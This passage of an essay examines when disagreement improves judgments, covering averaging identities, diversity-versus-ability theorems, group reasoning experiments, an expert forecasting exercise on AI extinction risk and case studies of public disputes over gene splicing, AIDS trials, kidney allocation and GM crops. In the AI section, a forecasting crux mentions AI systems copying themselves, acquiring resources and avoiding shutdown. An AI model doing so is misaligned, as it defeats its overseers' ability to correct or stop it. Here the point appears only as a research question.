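The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance, which measures how widely the estimates are spread. This follows from writing each error xᵢ − t as (xᵢ − m) + (m − t), squaring it, and averaging over all the estimates. The cross term, 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t), averages to zero because the estimates' deviations from their mean cancel out.

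Suppose a centre will draw 50 megawatts. One group of three engineers estimates 10, 30 and 80, and another estimates 10, 15 and 20.

| Estimates | Squared error of the average | Average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 80 | 100 | 967 | 867 |
| 10, 15, 20 | 1,225 | 1,242 | 17 |

The first group's average is 40, which is closer to the truth than any member's estimate. Everyone in the second group errs in the same direction, so almost all the error remains in their average of 15. The engineer's estimate of 20 is more accurate than that average.

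If a critic who says 90 joins the second group, the average rises to 33.75 and its squared error falls from 1,225 to 264. His estimate is 40 megawatts too high, and it improves the average because the group's worst estimate is too low by the same amount and its average was also too low. Similarly, Mill thought Rousseau's doctrines were further from the truth than the accepted opinion of the time, but he valued them because they contained truths that accepted opinion lacked.

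Disagreement doesn't always help. If someone who says 200 joins the first group, the variance rises from 867 to 5,450, but the members' average squared error rises by more. The group's average goes from 40 to 80, and the squared error of that average goes from 100 to 900. The identity is true of any set of numbers, so an official can't use it to decide which critics to invite.

### Can a diverse group beat a group of the best?

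Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a more ambitious result about searching for solutions in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In a small example of the idea, four designs for a cooling system, A, B, C and D, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Alice reaches D if she starts from A or B, but from C she sees no improvement and stops. Bob gets stuck at A and at B, but from C he reaches D. Averaged over the four starting points, Alice scores 3.75 and Bob 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Alice still score 3.75, but Alice and Bob together always reach D and score 4.

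The theorem assumes that:

- everyone ranks the solutions in the same way and never moves to a worse one;
- no individual reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- wherever the search stops short of the best solution, at least one type of solver can improve on it;
- one type of solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page draw a large pool of problem solvers at random, allowing more than one of each type. They prove that if the pool is large enough, a randomly chosen group of a suitable size will outperform a group of the same size containing the pool's best individuals. This happens because a large enough pool has so many copies of the best type that they fill the entire group of best individuals, and they all get stuck in the same place. A big enough random group includes every type, so it never gets stuck for good. In a computer simulation with less extreme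 conditions, random groups of ten averaged about 94.5 points out of 100, and groups of the ten best averaged about 92.6.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the paper's theorem was false as stated and needed another assumption. She argued that the repaired theorem was trivial because it compares a team that can always find the answer with copies of one person who can't. She attributed the simulation's result to the familiar benefits of randomness in search rather than to diversity among people.

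In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page, arguing that Abigail Thompson's criticisms were less damaging than she supposed. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) argued that the random groups in the simulation succeed because their members search differently, and that random selection matters only because it produces those differences. But when Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the problems were, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), they found that the random groups' advantage was sensitive to the change. Hong and Page's simulated problems have so little pattern that skill at one is little use for the next. Where problems resemble one another, expertise carries over and groups of experts can do better than random groups. Reactor safety is probably more like this, since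 understanding one cooling failure helps an engineer understand the next.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that nobody knows in advance which way of thinking a political problem will need, so the safest way to get enough different ones is to include everybody. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors with different experience each notice a different flaw in the case against a boy accused of murder.

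The jurors, however, agree that their task is to decide whether the evidence proves that the boy did it. The surgeon and the donor's widow would rank the possible kidney formulas differently, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It could apply to a narrower task on which they agree, such as finding errors in the survival figures. Even then, it shows only that a diverse group can outperform the best individuals under certain conditions, not that an electorate will outperform a committee of engineers.

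### Experiments on groups

The best experimental evidence that people can reach the truth by arguing comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

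In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the task to 143 students. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The discussions suggested that the groups reached the answer by reasoning rather than through imitation or peer pressure. But almost anyone can see the right answer to this task once someone points out what might be behind the 7 card, and few claims about a new technology are so easy to demonstrate.

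Henry Farrell, Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg put results like this at the centre of *Analytical Democratic Theory* (2022). They think critics of democracy exaggerate voters' biases and its defenders are too confident about the wisdom of crowds. People are lazy and biased when they look for reasons to support their own views, but more demanding when they judge other people's reasons. Biased reasoners can therefore correct one another if they disagree about the answer and have enough in common to want a good one. Nobody has much reason to look for flaws if everyone agrees at the start, and people who only want to win have no reason to admit flaws in their own arguments.

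An experiment supports the psychology. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers. They later showed some of the participants their own arguments as if another person had written them. More than half of those who didn't realize the argument was their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones.

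Charlan Nemeth's work suggests that a dissenter can help a group even when nobody else in it adopts the dissenting view. In *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions* (1987), she and Julianne Kwan showed people strings of letters such as "tDOGe" and asked for the first word they noticed. Nearly everyone saw "dog". The researchers then told some participants that most of their group had read the letters backwards and seen "god", and told others that only one person had. Those who heard about a majority began to read backwards more and forwards less. Those who heard about a lone dissenter tried forwards, backwards and mixed orders, and found more words.

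In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and two colleagues compared a sincere minority with three kinds of role-played opposition. The sincere minority stimulated better thinking than any of the role-played kinds, as Mill would have expected. An agency that assigns a staff member to argue against its plan may therefore benefit less than it would from one real opponent.

Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined millions of Wikipedia edits for *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019). They estimated editors' politics from how much each contributed to conservative and liberal articles, and checked the method with a survey. Teams with a balance of committed editors from both sides produced higher-quality articles than politically uniform teams. The difference was clearest for political subjects but also appeared for social issues and science. The mixed teams argued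 longer and more constructively than teams of moderates.

This was not an experiment, so good articles may attract a wider range of editors rather than result from one. Wikipedia also has strict rules about sources and neutral wording, and mixed teams appealed to its policies more often. Opponents on a talk page must cite a source for claims that would go unchallenged in a campaign leaflet, so the rules may explain much of the result.

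Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019) that people's estimates can become more accurate without hearing from opponents. They asked Republicans and Democrats factual questions on which the parties tend to err in different directions, such as how unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants then saw estimates from other members of their own party and could revise their answers. Both parties became more accurate, and the gap between them shrank. This contradicts the theory of group polarisation, which says that like-minded people become more extreme after talking together and so predicts that each party would move further from the truth. A likely reason for the improvement is that people with better estimates changed them less, which pulled the average towards the truth.

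Participants in the study by Becker and colleagues exchanged only numbers and could not make speeches or accuse anyone of disloyalty. The result is encouraging about how partisans handle facts, but it gives little evidence of how they would behave in a party meeting. A group may also still need opponents to raise questions that none of its members thought to ask.

### Experts who argued about AI and did not converge

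The debate over whether AI could destroy humanity is a harder case. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. Eleven were "concerned" specialists and eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. They read, wrote and talked to one another for eight weeks, and the institute published the results in 2024. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

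The concerned group and the sceptics were arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence on even the concerned group's small change. Of the six concerned members who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

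Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the failure. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So nearly all of the disagreement would probably remain even after the participants learned everything they expected to learn by 2030.

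Part of the dispute was about timing and which harms to count. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to begin with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both observations are true, but the groups had no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

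Other scholars who have worked with their opponents report more change in their views. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% called the matter complicated. Many in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful progress even if nobody gave up a theory.

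In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to locate more exactly where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They used language models to break what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks into premises and conclusions. They then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and classified the points on which each pair's reasoning was incompatible.

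| Type of disagreement | Extinction and other existential risks | Jobs | Relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

(Disputes over definitions make up the small remainder.)

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about what to expect from AI. LeCun expects it to develop gradually enough for people to build defences. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible and that there would be no second chance. In the debate about AI companionship, by contrast, Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but thinks contact with real people is preferable, so a better study of loneliness would not settle their disagreement.

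The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and its host favours scientific and technical talk. People also leave many of their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, and 42.5% of the value premises they recorded were implicit, so the share for values depends heavily on those inferences. Values played a larger part in disputes over relationships, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the main result is consistent with that of the forecasting project, where participants had eight weeks to voice values they had left unstated.

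If the experts disagree mostly about forecasts, their records might show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a tournament held in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, as the identity for averages would suggest. But both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while specialists had given 8.6%. Averaging could not correct this because both groups erred in the same direction, like the engineers who said 10, 15 and 20. The researchers also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential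 risk, so the scores do not show whom to believe about that risk.

The two groups' expectations for AI have since become much more alike. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts gave a 35% chance, and superforecasters 34%, that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts had over the previous nine months. Both groups had watched the same rapid progress, which probably did more than debate to bring their views closer. Both groups' forecasts may still be too low. Their median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes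 before the survey closed.

None of this shows that the original gap over catastrophe has closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimates of the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100: 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The report gives no matching figures for superforecasters, and a catastrophe on that scale need not be existential.

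The public was less optimistic about AI than experts and superforecasters, but also thought a disaster less likely. 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median member of the public said 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. An official who tried to reassure the public by arguing that such an event is unlikely would be disputing a worry that experts hold more strongly.

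## How public disputes have changed technologies and their rules

The specialists and forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks barely changed their minds. Such a dispute can still do some good if someone redesigns what the two sides are arguing about. Arie Rip, a Dutch chemist who became a scholar of science and society, made this case in a 1986 article, *Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment*. In formal technology assessment, a government asks analysts to assess a new technology's likely effects. Rip argued that a public controversy serves much the same purpose without anyone commissioning it. He owed his own career partly to a protest. As he recalls in *Things Can Be Done Here That Cannot So Easily Be Done Elsewhere* (Calvert and Rip, 2018), chemistry students at Leiden demanded an ethics course in 1969, and the department, worried about student protests, asked him to teach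 it.

Suppose a city plans a waste incinerator, and a nurse who lives nearby warns that it may release dioxins. The operator, the council and the residents now have to state what they want and what evidence they have. The operator admits that his emissions figures assume a furnace at full heat, so the residents ask about emissions when it starts up cold. He has to measure those, and the residents have to drop a claim about cancer that the measurements don't support. In the end, the operator fits an extra burner, or the council writes start-up limits into the permit.

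Rip thought a controversy teaches something only if the sides keep answering each other and somebody can turn what they learn into a design or a rule. Positions often harden, and the sides then stop answering each other. Asveld, van Dam-Mieras and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible innovation 3*, summarise a study of two Dutch energy projects in which the official assessment and the public argument rested on different values, and each exchange could leave both sides more entrenched.

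### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Biologists were the first to warn about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1974 many of them agreed to put off the riskier experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to settle the conditions for resuming. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, based its guidelines on the meeting's conclusions and ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how tightly they contained their organisms.

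When Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, it advertised the required public meeting in the classified section of a local paper, describing the project as a renovation and not mentioning recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Hardly anyone came. But some Harvard biologists opposed the plan, a Boston weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing for 23 June 1976, which was also the day the NIH released its guidelines. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" (Rice University, *From recombinant DNA to AI*).

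The NIH system left the management of risk to the people running the laboratory. Outsiders knew more than they did about how the laboratory was connected to the city. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and drawn attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. It also warned that the new laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Vellucci talked about sewers that overflowed into the river where he had fished as a boy. His worry about sewers proved justified four years later, when a company proposed a laboratory in East Cambridge and the city found that many buildings around the site relied on wooden pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements.

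In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which covered only P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended it by another three months. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose residents, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor, and explained his reasons in a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976). He had decided against a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutrals, and against a board of scientists because he thought it would be very hard to find any who hadn't already made up their minds.

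They met twice a week for four months and, according to Cambridge Day, worked like a jury, hearing both sides. They agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead with extra precautions. George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised them in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. On 7 February 1977 the council adopted their recommendations 9–0. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted in favour.

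The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding and banned P4 work. Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, put a community representative on their safety committees, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to detect escaped bacteria in their workers' guts. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

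The process took only seven and a half months from the first hearing, but it burdened scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard did important cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

The extra rules probably did not prevent much illness. The epidemics that people feared did not happen in places without such rules either, and most biologists came to regard the technique as safe. The better argument for the ordinance is that people accepted it. In 1980 and 1981 the Genetics Institute, a start-up with a Harvard founder, tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had not debated the research and had no rules for it. The founder said he would swallow anything the laboratory made. Two hundred residents turned up, the aldermen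 refused a permit, and the company left. It then faced hundreds more worried residents and a new ordinance in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Biogen, another young company, had already chosen Cambridge over its neighbours partly because, as one of its executives wrote, "the battle […] has been fought". When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, nobody came to the hearings to object.

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance helped establish the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. It probably did help, but the founders also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the city badly wanted new taxpayers after a 1980 state law limited property taxes. The industry also grew quickly in California, where companies looked for towns with lenient rules.

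Cambridge accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and by 1979 the committee that was supposed to enforce it had lost too many members to function. Nobody seems to have noticed the repeal until Biogen asked about the rules in 1980. Biogen then helped the city write a new version, which the council passed in 1981. Later revisions made the rules easier to update. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the federal guidelines take effect locally unless the health commissioner acts on them within sixty days.

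### AIDS patients and drug trials

The sociologist Steven Epstein described AIDS treatment activism in *Impure Science* (1996). In 1986 researchers tested AZT, the first drug to work against the virus, on 282 patients, about half of whom received a placebo. They stopped the trial after 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT had died. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in March 1987, the same month activists in New York founded ACT UP. Patients who wanted the next drug still had to join a trial, where they might get a placebo and often had to give up other medicines, including some that could prevent the pneumonia killing many of them.

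The patients knew that some trial participants had chemists analyse their capsules and dropped out if they were on the placebo. Others pooled their pills so that everyone got some of the drug, or secretly took forbidden medicines. As a result, a trial that looked rigorous could produce data that meant very little. The activists argued that researchers would learn more from a less tidy trial if patients were willing to join it and follow its rules. They wanted trials to admit people who took other medicines, include more women and drug users, and use placebos less. They also taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue the details, and found allies among statisticians who already preferred simple trials with a broad range of patients.

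In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed much of the government's AIDS research, endorsed a "parallel track", under which patients who couldn't join a trial could get the experimental drug while the trial went on. The same year the FDA approved an inhaled drug to prevent AIDS-related pneumonia, relying on a trial that community doctors had run in San Francisco. Activists soon had seats on the committees that planned federal trials. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which let it license a drug based on a surrogate measure, such as a patient's count of CD4 immune cells, if the company later confirmed that patients benefited. The main changes came two to five years after ACT UP began. Drug companies and officials who disliked regulation had also pushed for faster approval.

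Some activists came to regret part of what they had won. In the Concorde trial, researchers in Britain, Ireland and France divided 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms into a group that took AZT at once and a group that waited until the disease progressed. Early treatment raised CD4 counts but did not improve survival. After three years, 92% of the early group were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, before a large trial had shown its effects. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved the drug in December 1995, and combinations that included drugs of this type soon cut deaths dramatically, so speed probably saved lives in this case.

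The record is worse for cancer drugs, which now make up most accelerated approvals. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 of these cancer drug approvals, granted between 2013 and 2017, and found that after more than five years only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The activists had found a real mistake in how researchers ran trials, but their remedy was also flawed. It took thirty years to correct the flaw even partly, when Congress gave the FDA clear power in 2022 to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

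### The price of the kidney compromise

The kidney dispute is unusually well measured because the committee in charge, part of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), simulated its proposals before choosing among them. Congress established the OPTN in 1984 to match donated organs with patients. By the early 2000s, a patient's place in the queue depended mostly on waiting time. Recipients were getting older, and kidneys that might have lasted decades often went to people who would not live that long. American Medical News (2011) reported that patients aged 18 to 34 received 30% of kidneys in 1990 but only 13% in 2009.

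The committee first proposed ranking patients by how many extra years of life each would gain from a kidney. It presented the plan in Dallas in February 2007, with graphs showing which patients would gain and lose. Robinson described the meeting at a panel that Hendrix (2023) published as *Voices in the Code*. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would have fallen by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke at the meeting. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, and he pointed out that he would rank lower because he had kept his own kidneys working until he was older. The formula would also have favoured patients who were healthier to begin with, who were on the whole richer and whiter.

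The surgeons knew the survival curves better than Grawe did, but he could tell them how the formula affected someone who had done everything right.

It is hard to say how much his objection mattered. Robinson gives patients like Grawe part of the credit for defeating the plan, but OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* gives the plan's complexity as the reason, since a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next and hospitals didn't think they could keep everyone ready for surgery.

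The committee then considered age matching, which would have given priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The committee's chair, John Friedewald, told KFF Health News that it dropped the idea after the Department of Justice warned that age matching might be unlawful age discrimination (*Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*).

The rule that took effect in December 2014 left most of the old system in place. The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival, after children and a few other priority groups. Patients get credit for time on dialysis before their doctors put them on the list, which helps those whose doctors referred them late. Highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys, get many more points. Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National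 Kidney Allocation System*, set out what the simulations predicted for each option:

| Proposal | Life-years gained per year | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by life-years gained, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Ranking by life-years gained | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (the final rule) | 8,380 | 52% |

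The compromise gave up about 17,400 years of life annually compared with ranking by life-years alone, or two thirds of the possible gain, so that older patients could keep their share. Simulations cannot show whether that was right. The rule still uses age as one of four factors in the survival score, and 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25 qualified for the top group, while almost nobody over 55 did.

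The delay also did harm. The simulations imply that five years of transplants would have yielded more than 40,000 extra years of life if the committee had adopted its final rule in 2009, when it dropped ranking by life-years.

The early results were mostly good. According to the *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report*, the transplant rate for highly sensitised patients rose from 2.4% to 13.4% in the first year, and their median wait fell from more than 19 years to 3.2 years. Kidneys travelled further to reach them, so the proportion of shipped kidneys that spent over 24 hours on ice rose from 21.4% to 29.2%, and more of those were slow to start working. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* cites short-term studies that found more transplants for Black patients and other minorities. *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups* reports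 that deaths on the waiting list fell in all four groups it examined, but that transplant failures and deaths after transplant began to rise again among white and Black recipients. *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients* (2025) reports that a gap in access remains.

Robinson found that ten years of debate over kidney allocation scarcely mentioned geography, one of the biggest sources of unfairness, even though a patient's chance of getting a kidney could differ several-fold from one state to another. The rules began to change after Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued in 2017 over rules that would have sent a lung from just across the river to a less urgent patient in New Jersey, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). After OPTN removed the old boundaries for kidneys in 2021, transplant rates rose by 29% overall and 38% for Black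 candidates, according to OPTN's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation*, though a growing supply of donors probably explains some of the increase.

Word In Black's *Ending Race Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026) explains that doctors also kept using a race-based calculation of kidney function that made Black patients less likely to get a referral. Between January 2023 and June 2025, more than 21,000 transplant candidates had their waiting times corrected, by a median of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* describes a study that links the correction to more transplants for Black patients.

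A fair formula also achieves little if people don't follow it. The organisations that collect organs sometimes skip patients at the top of the list. They say they do so only to place poor-quality kidneys that hospitals keep refusing. A *New York Times* investigation, republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), found that this explanation was often untrue. The latest official OPTN/SRTR annual report calls skipping patients a growing concern.

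### Genetically modified crops

Britain's argument over genetically modified (GM) crops was at least as thorough as any of these, but it settled very little. By 1999 campaigners had pressured the big supermarkets into removing GM ingredients from their own brands. In the summer of 2003 the government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?", with hundreds of local meetings over six weeks. It collected about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

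Anyone could take part, so the participants were mostly the people who cared most. The organisers knew this might happen, so they also recruited 77 people with no involvement in the issue, who met in small groups. They were much less decided at first, but grew more worried as they learned more. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues then surveyed 1,363 members of the public. They found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about half took neither side. An official who treated the questionnaires as representative of the country would have badly overestimated the opposition.

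The most useful evidence came from field trials. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, had warned that the powerful weedkillers used with some GM crops might remove the weeds and insects that farmland birds eat. Farmers planted half of each field with a GM crop and half with an ordinary one, and researchers counted what lived in each half. GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, and GM maize was better. In March 2004 ministers agreed in principle to allow the maize and opposed the other two. Up to this point the case closely fits Rip's account, with a warning, a test and a decision that followed the evidence. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

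Counting weeds could not address the objections that a few companies would control the food supply or that the crops were unnatural. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, note that developers tend to treat worries about naturalness as too vague to deserve attention. Pesch (2021), in *Imaginaries of innovation*, describes a pattern in debates about new technology in which promoters promise too much, opponents respond by predicting disasters, and each side denies the other's right to be heard. But he adds that the concerns often still end up in regulations, in a form so undramatic that nobody recognises them as a result of the debate.

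The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for several years from 1998. It then required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient, and in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. Seventeen countries did so for all or most of their territory. In 2026 EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain, and British farmers grow none commercially.

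The rules have changed more for gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. England passed a separate law for such plants in 2023 and in November 2025 opened the way to selling food from them. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to treat many of them much like ordinary plants after a two-year delay. Breeders had found a technique that avoided some of the old objections, so these changes do not mean that either side won the argument.

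### Would quieter experts have done as well?

People write books about the Cambridge, AIDS and kidney disputes because those disputes produced results. If only ten of every hundred disputes improved a rule, and scholars wrote mainly about those ten, their readers would think that disputes nearly always improve rules. One failure can't correct that bias, but the failure of the GM crops dispute does show that early warnings, lay participation, good evidence and plenty of argument are not enough to improve a rule.

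Self-selection doesn't explain the difference either, because the ACT UP members who argued with Fauci and the people who filled in the GM questionnaires had all chosen to take part. But ACT UP offered reasons, which researchers could check regardless of who gave them, whereas the value of the questionnaires depended on whether the respondents resembled the public.

What each side stood to lose from a stalemate seems more important. AIDS patients needed drugs, and researchers needed patients who would follow instructions. Everyone in the kidney dispute wanted transplants to continue. The Cambridge scientists wanted to get back to work, and the city could hardly expect Harvard to leave. British shoppers, by contrast, lost nothing they could see by doing without GM food, so campaigners had no reason to settle for less than a ban. The three successful disputes also ended with a body that could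 write the rule and put it into effect, while authority over GM crops was split between London and Brussels, and Bayer could withdraw whatever they decided. It is also easier to compromise on points in a formula than on whether a crop should exist, although the field trials showed that ministers could decide crop by crop. Four cases with at least three differences between them are too few to show which difference mattered most. Nuclear power would make a useful fifth case, since it too produced decades of argument over a yes-or-no question.

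Experts working out of public view would probably have arrived at most of the Cambridge board's rules, which were the NIH guidelines with additions. The NIH had based those guidelines largely on what scientists agreed at Asilomar. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, credits the success of the Asilomar ban to its two-step strategy of containment, which scientists devised without a mayor's involvement. But the scientists had not produced a rule that the neighbours accepted, and the Somerville case suggests that this acceptance had some value.

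The AIDS activists' role would have been harder for others to fill. A few statisticians had similar ideas about trial design, but they did not know what patients were doing with their pills, and there is no evidence that the FDA would have moved as quickly without protesters outside its offices.

The reform of lung allocation offers a rough comparison with the kidney reform. In 2005, after several years of work mainly by specialists, OPTN replaced waiting time with a medical score for lungs, and deaths on the waiting list fell. This reform was quicker than the kidney reform and at least as effective, but the problem was also easier. Patients with failing lungs have no equivalent of dialysis, so it is natural to put the most urgent cases first. Specialists had no such obvious answer for kidneys, and if they had simply chosen the formula that yielded the most life-years, Grawe and thousands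 like him would have had good reason to fight it in court.

The committee might still have saved some time by asking a lawyer at the start. It began to consider age matching in 2009 and learned in August 2011 that the practice probably broke a law dating from the 1970s.

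## What hearing the other side does to a citizen

Most people affected by a technology never speak at a meeting about it, as Clive Grawe and the members of ACT UP did. They talk about it at home or at work, and some of them vote. Mill expected hearing opponents to help calm bystanders like these more than it helped the debaters. Political scientists have tried to test this, but it is hard to measure how much opposition a person hears.

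### Ways to measure exposure

Voting researchers in the middle of the twentieth century guessed people's exposure to opposing views from their backgrounds. If Catholics leaned towards the Democrats and businessmen towards the Republicans, the researchers assumed that a Catholic businessman felt pressure from both sides. They didn't check whether he talked about politics with anyone. Later studies mostly failed to find that such "cross-pressures" kept people from voting, and by the late 1970s the idea had few followers.

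Mutz (2002) revived the idea in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, using a telephone survey of 780 Americans from the autumn of 1996. Interviewers asked respondents for the first names or initials of up to three people with whom they discussed politics, which produced more than 1,700 names. They then asked five questions about each person, such as which presidential candidate that person favoured and how often the two disagreed. Mutz gave more weight to partners with whom the respondent often talked politics.

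This method misses anyone beyond the third name, and it relies on respondents to know what their friends think. In a 1992 survey that also interviewed the friends, 78% of respondents' reports about a friend's choice of candidate were right, and 12% showed signs that respondents had projected their own preference onto the friend. Mutz argues that the respondent's perception matters more than the friend's actual opinion, since a friend who hides her opinion puts no pressure on anyone.

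Other researchers ask people how often they come across views they disagree with. These surveys are inexpensive and can cover television and social media as well as friends, but Kobilke (2024), in *Cross-Cutting Exposure*, warns that people forget, want to look open-minded, and tend to overestimate how much their friends agree with them. Network data, such as the party affiliations of a person's contacts, avoid those errors. But they show only that two people are connected, and a Republican and a Democrat who share an office may never discuss politics.

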